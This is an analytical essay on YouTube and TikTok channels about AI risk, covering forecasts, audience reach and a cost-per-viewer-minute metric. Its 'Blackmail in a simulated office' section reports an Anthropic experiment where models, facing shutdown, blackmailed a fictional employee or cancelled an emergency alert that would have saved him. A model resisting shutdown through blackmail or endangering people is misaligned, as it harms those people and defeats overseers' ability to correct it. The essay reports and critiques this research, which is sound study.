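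In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of its forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes.

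If AI in Context had given the pessimists about AI progress equal time in July 2025, its viewers would have had a less accurate picture of the next 16 months. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus doubted that the stumbling AI agents of mid-2025 could become great at research within six months, and pointed to the field's long history of broken promises. He was right about that deadline, since at the end of 2025 the models helped a lot with programming but less with the rest of AI research. A year later, however, his general scepticism looked much weaker.

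The complaint about the authors' judgement has held up better. Less than three months before the November update, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's estimate implied. So the authors' hunch about 2027 did better than the model meant to support it, and viewers had good reason to want to know which of the two they were trusting. Faster progress is also weak evidence of whether future AI systems will have hostile goals or take control, the parts of the story that frighten people.

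### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's blackmail experiment seemed to offer a real example of an AI system resisting shutdown, which Miles's robot couldn't. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the company's summary of the experiment, which tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail, corporate espionage or worse "when these behaviors were necessary to pursue their goals". Anthropic found at least some of this behavior in models from every major developer it tested.

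In the best-known scenario, a model in an office role had access to company email and a vague goal, such as promoting global cooperation. The emails showed that an employee called Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m., and that he was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to expose the affair, though nobody had told it to.

But the researchers had invented Johnson and his company, written the emails, and put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same inbox. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, and that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that these models could choose blackmail under pressure, even when they recognised it as unethical, but not how often an AI would do so in an ordinary office, where the choice is rarely this stark.

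In a second, more extreme scenario, an accident trapped the employee in a server room where the temperature was rising and the oxygen was running out. The model could cancel the emergency alert, and some models did in more than 90% of runs.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz made a video about these results for his channel, Species, and it flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told creators at an event in Berkeley that he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and that the video became a hit with 10 million views. No other version ran alongside it for comparison, so other factors may have contributed, but the turnaround is decent evidence that the title mattered.

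Just 16 seconds into the video, the narrator says that an AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee", according to *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. This list, which still has the old title in its name, matches claims to timestamps and cites a Newsweek article for this one. The new title didn't misrepresent the video, but it advertised the most contrived scenario in the study in words that suggest a real victim. The old title was misleading too, because the target was a fictional employee, not a researcher.

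The list gives page numbers in Anthropic's appendix, which makes this video easier to check than most. The narrator calls the experiment a "sting operation" within the first minute. He also reports that the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when researchers told Claude not to use personal affairs as leverage. A drop that large suggests that fairly simple instructions help, but the narrator calls the remaining 37% disturbingly high.

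Later he says that Claude blackmailed the employee in 6.5% of cases when it believed it was in a test and 55% when it believed the situation was real. Those two rates can't average to 96%, so they must come from a different version of the experiment, in which Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the scenario was real and sorted the runs by what it wrote. The video doesn't tell viewers that the figures come from different versions.

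The narrator also says that the "godfathers of AI" endorse the results. The source list has no entry for this claim. It does cite talks by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but they are labelled 2024, a year before the experiment. In another passage, he says that AI models train other models without people checking the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the sources for that passage, describes a method in which people compare a system's attempts and a second model learns to predict their choices. Leaving those people out makes the process sound less controlled than it is.

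The gaming streamer Asmongold retold the story again when he played the video to his own audience. Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown* is a machine transcript with his remarks mixed in. He quickly grasped the central idea and explained in his own words that a system that has to keep operating will treat any threat to its existence as bad. But he also took the models' behaviour as a possible sign of sentience, and doubted that it was a problem anyone needed to solve. When the narrator asked whether an AI would kill to stay on, he said, "Of course it would." He was a newcomer who understood Miles's lesson but missed most of the experimental conditions, though this is only one viewer's reaction.

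AI Explained made a calmer video from the same research, *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, with chapters on what prompts the behaviour and whether the models have any inherent desire for it. The video includes nearly all the facts that Spartz needed for a scary title, but its chapter on murder lasts 47 seconds. The next chapter spends two minutes and 40 seconds on a question any careful viewer should ask, whether the models realised that they were in a scenario.

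### Present harms and the case for stories

Stories about future catastrophe also tend to push today's problems into the background. In the AI 2027 video, a cheap AI model replaces workers worldwide and large protests break out across the United States. Floyd calls this "just a sideshow" and says the real action is inside the labs. That makes sense for the plot, but to a viewer worried about their job, it may sound as if the makers think that worry is trivial. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy has complained that the fight over AI safety undermines policy at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

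AI in Context made this choice openly. When Messinger and Floyd launched the channel, they wanted to offer a better framework than coverage that focuses exclusively on ethical issues, which they saw as only part of the story. They haven't ignored present harms. Their second video was about a chatbot that posted Nazi abuse, and their first ends with warnings about jobs and concentrated power. Omissions don't always make a script more frightening. Hank Green's SciShow episode, for example, dropped the word "extinction" from the statement it paraphrased.

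Creators defend their approach by arguing that a careful lecture does no good if nobody watches it. Spartz has moved from industry news to stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because he thinks "telling stories" reaches "the most primal caveman emotion". Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of Palisade Research, told creators in Berkeley that technical terms mean nothing to people outside the field. He had learned to explain his work by talking to strangers in bars and airports, who usually asked to hear more when he said "I think we might all die". Lifland thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. One forum reader who already knew AI 2027 found the video more affecting than the text.

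A commenter on Messinger and Floyd's announcement had the opposite intuition and made a good case for it, arguing that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract model with its assumptions and alternatives stated. Viewers can check an argument step by step, but they have to take a predicted date on faith. Another forum user showed the AI 2027 video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

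The viewing figures only partly support the defence. The story in the AI 2027 video clearly brought in a huge audience, but people watched an average of just 29% of the video. That was a little more than the figure of about 23% for an ordinary explainer on AI risk that 80,000 Hours had made earlier, but less than the almost 35% for its similar explainer on biological threats, which had no fictional plot.

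## How videos find viewers, and who the viewers are

Viewers who leave a video early also affect who else sees it, because YouTube decides whom to show a video to partly by how earlier viewers responded. This makes YouTube good at finding people who will enjoy a video about AI risk, but makers' published figures seldom show whether those people had never thought about the subject or had already watched ten videos on it.

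### From the first viewers to a wider audience

YouTube usually shows a new video's thumbnail first to people who have some connection to the channel, such as subscribers, placing it on their home pages and beside similar videos. It records who clicks, how long they watch and whether they press "like". If they respond well, it shows the video to people with similar tastes and then to a wider group; otherwise, it shows the thumbnail less and less. YouTube doesn't publish the exact formula, but a person's viewing history strongly influences what it recommends to them.

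Clicks matter in combination with viewing time. Suppose 6% of people click on one thumbnail and watch for an average of five minutes, while 4% click on another and watch for ten. The first thumbnail produces an average of 18 seconds of viewing each time it is shown and the second produces 24, so the one with fewer clicks does better. A lurid title can backfire if people leave as soon as they see what the video is about, although using the word "murder" in a title doesn't seem to have hurt Drew Spartz's viewership.

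AI in Context tests a few thumbnails against each other when it launches a video. According to an 80,000 Hours post about the process, a test runs for about six hours because the results often change between the third hour and the sixth, then settle. Someone checks the numbers almost continuously for the first few days. The team makes dozens of thumbnails per video, most of them after launch, and usually changes the title at a different time so it can tell which change made the difference. Probably at least two of the winning thumbnails for its three long videos were made after launch day. Large text works well, and the team was surprised to find that graphs do too. Showing the presenter's face helps only sometimes.

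The team once tried to choose thumbnails before launch by running them as paid advertisements, but the results didn't match what happened after launch. This was only one attempt, but people who see an advertisement probably respond differently from people who get the video as a YouTube recommendation. Tests after launch have a similar weakness because they measure the response of whoever sees the thumbnail that day. The thumbnail that does best among keen followers of AI news may not be the best one for a new viewer a month later. When views are low, the team sometimes stops testing and keeps the best thumbnail in place while YouTube looks for the right audience.

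Makers also ask supporters to promote their videos. When the third video came out, 80,000 Hours asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to share it, like it or leave a comment, to "get the algorithm on our side". Shares can reach new people, but likes and comments from forum readers may help less, because those readers know the subject well and YouTube may respond by recommending the video to more people like them.

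Petr Lebedev, formerly of Veritasium and Palisade Research, has had trouble reaching new viewers on his own channel, SciencePetr, even though it gained about 40,000 subscribers within a few months in 2026. SciencePetr's appeal for funding, *AI safety YouTube channel*, names distribution as the most likely reason the project would fail, because the videos reach existing subscribers but don't appear in YouTube's suggestions for everyone else. YouTube must have shown his work to many non-subscribers at some point for the channel to grow that much. But a channel can probably reach most of the easily interested viewers quite quickly, and after that it needs a much better title or a different subject.

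People who have never watched a video about AI risk will rarely see one by chance. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI from 2026, found that videos embracing the technology outnumbered critical ones by about three to one. Existential risk accounted for 8% of the views of critical videos, compared with 22% for the theft of artists' work and 19% for deepfakes. If critical videos got a quarter of all views, existential risk got about 2%. This estimate is rough because the three-to-one ratio is based on the number of videos, not views, and because language models classified the videos. Still, someone scrolling through videos about AI is much more likely to see one that embraces the technology than one about extinction.

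### What AI in Context's traffic shows

AI in Context started with no subscribers, but Messinger reports that its parent charity, 80,000 Hours, announced the AI 2027 video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. The video had nearly two million views after a week and over three million after a month, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). If every recipient of the newsletter had watched once, they would account for about a quarter of the first week's views and less than 6% of the 8.9 million views by late December. The true share must be far lower, since most people don't open any given newsletter, and fewer still watch a 34-minute video because of it.

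Messinger also reports that 4% of the AI 2027 video's views (about 356,000) came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% (about 30,000) for the MechaHitler video. Messinger attributes the difference to people sharing the first video more in group chats and on social media. YouTube can't identify where every click comes from, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The figures also don't show who received the links, so views from a chat for AI researchers are counted together with views from links sent to sceptical relatives.

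The first video's click-through rate rose over time, which is unusual. Messinger takes this to mean that the people YouTube recommended the video to liked it even more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. This may be right, but the team was also improving the title and thumbnail at the time, and Messinger calls that work crucial. YouTube also counts only clicks on thumbnails shown on its own pages, so newsletter readers who followed the emailed link wouldn't have affected the rate. The rise does suggest that the video appealed to people well beyond the charity's followers, though they may have been regular viewers of other videos about AI.

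By late December 2025, the two videos had brought the channel about 247,000 subscribers. If each of them had watched the MechaHitler video once, they would account for about 9% of its 2.7 million views. So unless many subscribers watched it repeatedly, at least nine in ten views came from people who hadn't subscribed.

Most of those people didn't subscribe afterwards either. About one view in 45 of the first video led to a new subscription, and about one in 54 of the second. On most days after the second video came out, the first still got more views. YouTube was recommending individual videos rather than the channel, so a maker can have a huge hit and still need to find an audience again for the next video.

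### Borrowing an audience, or buying one

ControlAI's results are the clearest comparison between building an audience and paying to reach someone else's. The paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views and the group's sponsored SciShow episode drew 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Everything on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, so the two paid videos together got about 425 times as many.

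The comparison probably makes borrowing creators' audiences look a little more effective than it is. ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026 but doesn't give the views for each one, and the two it mentioned to a newspaper were presumably among the most successful. It also says that the creators have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but that figure counts people more than once if they subscribe to several of the channels.

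Even so, two videos with well over a million views are a good result for a sponsor. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) reports that 65,759 sponsored videos drew 19.1 billion views in the first half of 2025, an average of about 290,000 each. ControlAI's two averaged roughly six times as many, which mainly shows that it chose popular channels. Finding out whether the subject attracted or repelled viewers would require comparing each video with the same creator's usual numbers.

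A creator's recommendation brings in far fewer viewers than a video on the creator's own channel. Hank Green urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to "every person on the internet". Messinger could see no clear effect on its views, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green. People who watch almost anything Green makes don't necessarily follow his link to someone else's half-hour documentary.

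Some of the people ControlAI reaches join its mailing list, so it can contact them directly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. It's unclear how many joined because of a video.

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million between 2023 and mid-2025 on social media advertisements and sponsorships with YouTube creators, then cut back because the spending wasn't attracting promising users cheaply enough. The charity was looking for people who might change careers, so a campaign aimed at ordinary voters could judge the same results quite differently.

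The marketing spending also helped AI in Context indirectly by building up the charity's newsletter, which doubled from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. The newsletter then brought the AI 2027 video some of its first viewers, help that a new channel without such a parent would not have had. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that the list grew more slowly in late 2025, after the charity scaled back this marketing.

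Makers can also pay to promote their own videos. Dads Against AGI, the organisation behind the podcast For Humanity, has asked donors to fund a sustained advertising campaign to "wake up new audiences" after the podcast passed 100,000 subscribers. Advertisements can reach people who would never have chosen the video, but many of them will have no interest in it. Michaël Trazzi suspects that some AI safety podcasts got many of their views from advertising, and suggests comparing likes with views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a rate of 0.25%, far below normal. AI in Context's first video had about 363,000 likes, or 4% of views, so it shows no sign of heavy advertising. The check is less reliable for videos released since YouTube loosened its definition of a view in August 2026.

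### Age, sex and country

Few makers publish anything about who their viewers are, and the figures that exist are the makers' own. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) reports that the show has 150,000 YouTube subscribers, that 80% of its audience is in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and that 96% is male. Shapira isn't happy about the last figure but notes that the online communities where people first worried about AI risk were also very male. This similarity is only weak evidence that the show draws heavily on those communities, because many technology channels have mostly male viewers.

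Trazzi published figures for his TikTok account in September 2025 because he thought critics underrated its audience by assuming that people who watch short clips are young and easily distracted. He reported that 88% of his viewers were over 25 and 61% were over 35. A third were in the United States, and more than half were in rich countries. He had a reason to choose flattering figures, since he was arguing for a higher score for his work at the time, but they are still evidence against the stereotype that TikTok is for teenagers.

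Janet Oganah says her audience is about 70% women, almost the reverse of Shapira's. She began with practical advice about AI at work and told Shapira that she tries to take her followers "from the tactical to the existential". Another Frame fellow, Lauren, reviews books on TikTok. She said her viewers don't look for information about AI and are "pretty hostile" to anything involving it, so she adds the subject to her videos gradually.

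Abramovitch thinks Computerphile's viewers are largely young people interested in science and technology who enjoy academic puzzles. Anyone who has seen the channel would probably agree, but he gives no measurements. Aric Floyd and Chana Messinger of AI in Context have also appeared on Computerphile, so it has introduced the same sort of viewer to more than one specialist channel.

None of these makers reports viewers' politics, and even a full set of demographic figures would reveal little about what viewers believed before watching. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking about an October 2025 American survey, found that demographics barely explained who worried about AI and that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Shapira's 96% figure is useful to someone who wants to reach more women, but it doesn't show whether the men were already convinced.

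### How to tell newcomers from the convinced

A talk on AI risk can attract mostly people who already take the risk seriously. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, 93% had agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 16 of them (18%) had heard little or nothing about the argument before that day. Attending a free evening lecture takes more effort than clicking on a video, so a video's audience is probably less skewed. But a video title about everyone dying is likely to put off some of the people who would also skip the lecture.

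The survey also shows that someone can be new to the argument without being sceptical of its conclusion. Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave similar estimates of the risk to those who knew a lot. Much of the wider public may be in this position, since 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Counting everyone who agrees with that statement as "already convinced" would include most American voters before AI in Context existed. Researchers would learn more by asking people how much they had heard about the argument and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and counting them as convinced only if they gave a serious probability.

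It would also have to question viewers before they watched. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when some people may have misremembered how much they had known. YouTube makers can't easily question viewers in advance, because they don't know who will click. A polling company could ask several thousand people about many subjects, including AI, then ask the same people a few months later which videos they had seen. If 3% of a sample of 5,000 had seen a particular video, the pollsters would have the earlier opinions of about 150 viewers, enough to tell a mostly convinced audience from a mostly unconvinced one.

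A link to a survey under the video would be cheaper but much worse. Suppose 200,000 of a video's million viewers were already convinced. If 4% of them and 1% of the others fill in the survey, each group will send 8,000 answers, and half the audience will appear to have been convinced when the true share was a fifth. Something like this may have happened when AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, spread a survey as widely as it could. An organiser who commented on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* estimated from the timing of the answers that half came from Rob Miles's audience. Miles evidently has many viewers who will fill in a form about AI safety, but their answers can't show what the rest of his viewers are like.

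Makers already have better information than this on their YouTube dashboards, which show how many views come from non-subscribers, which other videos sent viewers to theirs, and which other channels their viewers watch. A list of those channels would show whether the MechaHitler video mostly circulated among people already interested in AI risk, who also watch Miles, Species and Doom Debates, or got much further, to people who watch cooking and football. Messinger doesn't include such a list in the retrospective and admits that the team has no good data on who is watching.

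Outsiders can roughly estimate how many of a video's views came from new people by subtracting the channel's usual view count. The physics presenter Mithuna Yoganathan's video about AI 2027 got about eight times her usual views, so by this method about seven eighths came from people who don't normally watch her. A campaigner would hope for new viewers on a specialist channel but may prefer the regulars on a physics channel. Yoganathan's regulars came for physics, while the extra viewers probably include many people who were watching everything they could find about AI 2027. For the same reason, a high share of subscribers in the audience is a bad sign for Doom Debates, which specialises in AI risk, but quite a good one for Kurzgesagt, a general science channel.

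### Which channels reach new people

Doom Debates probably has the most convinced audience of the main channels. Shapira says its viewers are passionate and "very much invested in the show", and that they know what they are clicking on. Each video gets about 2,000 hours of viewing, which is only 48 seconds per subscriber, so a small core must do most of the watching. The show best reaches other people through guests with their own followings. One Frame fellow, who makes video essays on social issues, told Shapira that he found the show through a debate with the sports scientist Mike Israetel.

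Many of Miles's viewers answer surveys about AI safety, which suggests that his own channel also attracts people with a strong interest in the subject. Computerphile therefore remains his better way to reach newcomers.

Rational Animations is harder to judge because it has published subscriber numbers but no breakdown of its viewers. Its videos about Clever Hans and shared knowledge averaged only about 1.2 views per subscriber, so regular viewers could account for most of those views. But a video about a horse or a logic puzzle can attract people who would never click on one labelled "AI safety".

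Species has reached far beyond its regular audience at least once. The Philadelphia Inquirer put its subscribers at more than 300,000 in April 2026, about four times the number in August 2025. If all of them had watched Spartz's video with 10 million views once, they would account for only about 3% of its views. Asmongold's audience, which had come to watch a gamer, may have been the least prepared of all, and Spartz reached it without paying a sponsorship fee.

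AI in Context has the best evidence of wide reach. Its AI 2027 video had far more views than even Rational Animations had subscribers, so people who already followed the subject closely can't account for most of those views unless they watched it many times. In the comments, some sceptics complained of fear-mongering or objected that language models are just "prediction tools" that can't become superintelligent. But 97.3% of the people who rated the video liked it, so either the sceptics were few or most of them didn't rate it. The video probably reached millions of people who hadn't heard the whole argument before, though how many of them were already uneasy about AI is unknown.

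TikTok creators depend even more on recommendations, since people there mostly watch whatever comes next. Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views. By his figures, about 217,000 people watched it to the end and 11,000 started following him, or 0.8% of views, compared with 2.2% for AI in Context's first video. Some people in the field think a clip is valuable mainly because anyone who watches it will see more videos on the same subject. That is plausible, but the next video could just as easily promote a course on making money with chatbots.

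Kurzgesagt and SciShow are the channels most likely to have reached viewers who came for something other than AI risk, though neither has published a survey of its viewers' opinions on the subject. SciShow's viewers weren't necessarily neutral about AI. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that some of Green's fans suspected a chatbot had written "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos. It hadn't, but he had relied on AI earlier in the process, and he apologised publicly after the backlash. People who object this strongly to a presenter's use of AI may be glad to hear that AI companies are reckless. But they may also think the technology is bad and overrated, which would give them little reason to fear that it will take over the world.

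Oganah's and Lauren's audiences probably differ most from the usual audience for AI risk videos. Their followers already watch them for advice about work or books, so neither woman needs strangers to click on a video about extinction. But most of what these followers see is still about work or books. Oganah had made 247 videos by February 2026, and her audience figures don't show how many of her viewers had watched one about AI risk.

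## What a minute of attention costs

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published a method for comparing the cost of AI safety videos. Abramovitch awards grants through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, and Chen works on Manifund and co-founded the Frame Fellowship. They wanted a common unit for this work, like the years of healthy life that donors use to compare global health charities. Half an hour of viewing by one of Janet Oganah's followers adds as much to total watch time as half an hour by a Doom Debates regular, but a donor might pay much more for one than for the other, so the method tries to allow for such differences.

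### The formula

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × length in minutes × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message.

Dividing this by the cost gives QAVM per dollar. The first three terms give ordinary viewer-minutes. Abramovitch used records from the creators who sent them and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watches a third of a video. The evaluator chooses the other three terms, which are scores.

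Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world. It rises if viewers are influential, rich, unusually talented or at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expects most audiences to score between 1 and 10, though he suggests that an audience of just the American president might score a billion.

Fidelity measures how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is, compared with the average Rob Miles video, which scores 1. Someone who would trade four minutes of a podcast for one minute of a Miles video should score the podcast 0.25.

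Alignment of message, which is unrelated to AI alignment, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a video's message matches what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that calls for building AI as fast as possible. A campaigner for a pause would give the first video a 1. ControlAI and 80,000 Hours could therefore agree on every channel's viewing figures and costs and still rank the channels differently. The importance of the message also affects both the fidelity and alignment scores, so an evaluator can easily reward or penalize a video twice for the same opinion.

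Abramovitch counts equipment, editing and salaries as costs, values unpaid work at what the maker could have earned, and subtracts income from advertising and sponsors. This is a sensible way to estimate how much support a channel would need if everyone were paid, but it gives strange results for channels that nearly support themselves. He put the costs of The Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 over two years and its income at $500,000. Dividing by the remaining $250,000 instead of the full cost triples the podcast's apparent cost-effectiveness, which would be infinite if the podcast broke even.

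### Better value than advertising

Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, ranked highest. Abramovitch concluded that well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well, and that long podcasts and short clips did not, although The Cognitive Revolution is a long podcast. Rational Animations ranked eighth both before and after the quality adjustment. It had many views, but Abramovitch says it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

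A dollar spent on a good channel bought roughly 150 to 300 QAVM. For comparison, Abramovitch and Austin worked out what a dollar would buy in other ways:

- Paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes.
- Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about three cents for a view of 15 seconds, which comes to about 8 viewer-minutes.
- A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes, or 24 QAVM if an American audience scores 3.

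The gap between 8 and 300 looks enormous partly because the 8 isn't adjusted for quality. Comparing plain minutes is fairer. Mox's advertisement for a creator fellowship puts AI safety videos at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, 15 times as many as advertising buys. The Super Bowl audience's quality score of 3 may also be too low. Abramovitch later said that income was a decent rough guide to audience quality, and that by that measure the average American would score 7. The Super Bowl advertisement would then get more than 50 QAVM per dollar, about a third of what the weaker of the good channels achieved. But the comparison leaves out the cost of making the advertisement and gives it full marks for fidelity, even though nobody can explain much in 30 seconds. Good channels probably beat advertising, but by less than the headline numbers suggest.

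The cost of a minute of attention from YouTube promotion depends heavily on how long the viewers it brings in keep watching. Before launching AI in Context, 80,000 Hours made two ten-minute explainers and paid to promote them. It reported that the average viewer of the AI video watched 58.7% of it, or nearly six minutes. If such a view cost three cents, a dollar would buy almost 200 viewer-minutes. But the charity later gave a figure of only about 23% for the same video, and a commenter found it suspicious that 1.1 million views had produced only 500 likes. Michaël Trazzi uses likes per view to test engagement, and by that measure AI in Context's first video scored about 90 times higher.

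80,000 Hours also found that an extra hour of attention cost about a hundred times less when it advertised a video rather than an article. The articles already existed, so only the videos added production costs, and including these cut the difference to about ten times.

### What Miles cost

For Miles's channel, the number of minutes watched per dollar depends heavily on what one counts. Abramovitch's estimates of 31.6 million viewer-minutes and $1 million give about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles's own figures of 46.4 million minutes and roughly $300,000 in grants give about 155. Including the estimated 97 million minutes spent watching his AI videos on Computerphile raises the figure further.

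| Minutes counted | Per dollar, if the cost was $1 million | Per dollar, if the cost was $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate for Miles's channel (31.6 million) | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's records for his channel (46.4 million) | 46 | 155 |
| His channel and Computerphile (143.7 million) | 144 | 479 |

The $1 million is Abramovitch's rough valuation of ten years of Miles's work at $100,000 a year, whoever paid for it, while the $300,000 is what Miles believes he received in grants. If his time was worth $100,000 a year and he worked on videos full time, he covered the other $700,000 by accepting a low income, possibly with help from his paying supporters. A donor who looked only at grants would then think the videos were cheaper to make than they were. But the channel publishes so rarely that he may not have spent ten full years on it, so $1 million could easily be too high.

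The lower figure is also doubtful. Abramovitch had found a public record of Miles receiving about $300,000 over three years from a single source, the Long-Term Future Fund. The AI research tool Miles used for his total may have found the same grants and missed the rest.

Including Computerphile makes sense for a donor who wants to know what supporting Miles achieved. But Computerphile also paid for filming and editing, and had built the audience before he arrived. The figure of 479 includes all of the time Computerphile's viewers spent watching but leaves out the channel's costs.

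The quality scores widen the range further. Abramovitch gave Miles 12 for audience, and Trazzi's comparisons between channels imply that Miles's overall score was also 12. With that score, the first estimate in the table becomes about 380 QAVM per dollar and the last about 5,700.

### Trazzi's objections

Trazzi had a personal reason to check the numbers, since his TikTok account ranked badly. He and Abramovitch had also argued before, over Trazzi's August 2025 Manifund appeal, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, which asked for $2,000 a week to post clips full time. Trazzi expected this to cost about $4 per thousand views at best, compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok advertisements. Abramovitch doubted that reposting clips was full-time work and thought students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. Trazzi replied that he spent five or six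 hours a day searching podcasts for good passages and another two or three editing and uploading them. Drew Spartz sided with Trazzi, arguing that making content is highly skilled work and that YouTube channels normally need years to gain a meaningful audience.

Chen, by contrast, had made a small donation to Trazzi. Abramovitch has said that he and Chen planned their study before Trazzi's appeal, and that any bias he has is against projects that spend freely.

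Trazzi's main complaint was about the data. The published figure for his TikTok account was 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, based on view counts and an assumption about how much of each clip people watched. Trazzi's first correction raised it to 389, but he counted only the $8,000 for the four weeks that donors had paid for. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had posted for 13 weeks and that the unpaid weeks should count too, for a total of $26,000. Trazzi accepted this cost and reported 4.15 million minutes watched over the whole period, which gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

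Trazzi was right about the more important number. Even on Abramovitch's terms, the published figure was too low by a factor of nearly nine. It implied that people watched a clip for an average of about five seconds, while Trazzi's records imply nearly 50. They disagreed about how the error happened. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes and received views. Trazzi said that TikTok doesn't make the total easy to find, and that Abramovitch had asked on the day he planned to publish and hadn't followed up.

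Even with the corrected figure, the two men disagreed about how cost-effective the clips were, because their quality scores differed by a factor of ten. Abramovitch gave the account an overall score of 0.1, which turns 160 viewer-minutes per dollar into 16 QAVM. Trazzi gave it about 1, which keeps the figure at 160 and puts the account among the good channels. He argued that his viewers were older and richer than people assume, and that they spent most of their time on clips of two minutes or more. He had first given the clips 0.9 for fidelity. The researcher Neel Nanda objected that TikTok viewers mostly scroll past, and Trazzi halved the score after noticing that even The Cognitive Revolution had only 0.5.

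Trazzi thought Abramovitch was too generous to podcasts in assuming that people watch a third of each episode. People watched about 12% of Trazzi's own most popular interviews, and if that is typical, the assumption makes a podcast look almost three times as cost-effective as it is. This affected only the makers who hadn't sent their own records. The estimate for the Future of Life Institute's podcast had a worse problem. Abramovitch divided the views of the institute's whole channel by an estimated cost of $500,000, which gives 34 views per dollar. Trazzi suspected that the $500,000 was the cost of the podcast alone, in which case its roughly one million views come to 2 per dollar. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had estimated more for this entry than for any other.

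Their argument about paid views was partly a misunderstanding. Abramovitch saw nothing wrong with makers buying viewers, since the advertising bill appears in their costs. Chen suggested that perhaps more makers should do it. Counting paid views this way works if the makers report real watch time, but estimates can be badly wrong. If a podcaster buys views of a 90-minute episode for three cents each and everyone leaves after 15 seconds, the advertising buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A calculation that assumes everyone watches a third of the episode would give 1,000. Trazzi also thought that paid viewers were much less likely to care about the subject or do anything about it. The evaluator could adjust the audience score for this, but only if they know which viewers the maker paid for.

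### Where Miles's 12 came from

Trazzi also asked why Miles's audience should score 12 when Rational Animations' audience scored only 4. Abramovitch had raised Miles's score after an informal poll in which about 50 people all named Miles first. He started the poll because he and Chen disagreed about whether the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel belonged on the list. He has since explained that he polled about 46 of the people in person over three days, at Mox's space in San Francisco and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. The other four were acquaintances who work in AI safety. Three people said they work in the field because of Miles's videos.

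Abramovitch accepts that this biased his sample toward San Francisco and people interested in AI safety. Trazzi also objected that finding talented people at these gatherings who watch Miles doesn't show that most of Miles's viewers are talented. Fifty admirers are a tiny part of an audience that has watched for 46 million minutes. The three careers are better evidence, since even a few capable researchers could justify the cost of the channel. But nobody polled Rational Animations viewers in the same way.

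Spartz suggested using advertising rates as a more objective measure of an audience's value. He said advertisers pay roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long YouTube video, and 10 to 100 times less for short ones. Trazzi reported that advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand on his YouTube channel, and used this to argue for a much higher score than Abramovitch had given it. These prices at least come from people spending their own money. But advertisers want viewers who buy things, so a wealthy viewer who already donates to AI safety is worth more to them than a sceptical voter with little to spend.

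### The first minute and the sixtieth

Under QAVM, an hour watched by one person counts the same as a minute watched by each of 60 people, if the quality scores are the same. Michael Dickens, who commented on the ranking, thought the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. Another commenter would rather have had 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour of in-depth material.

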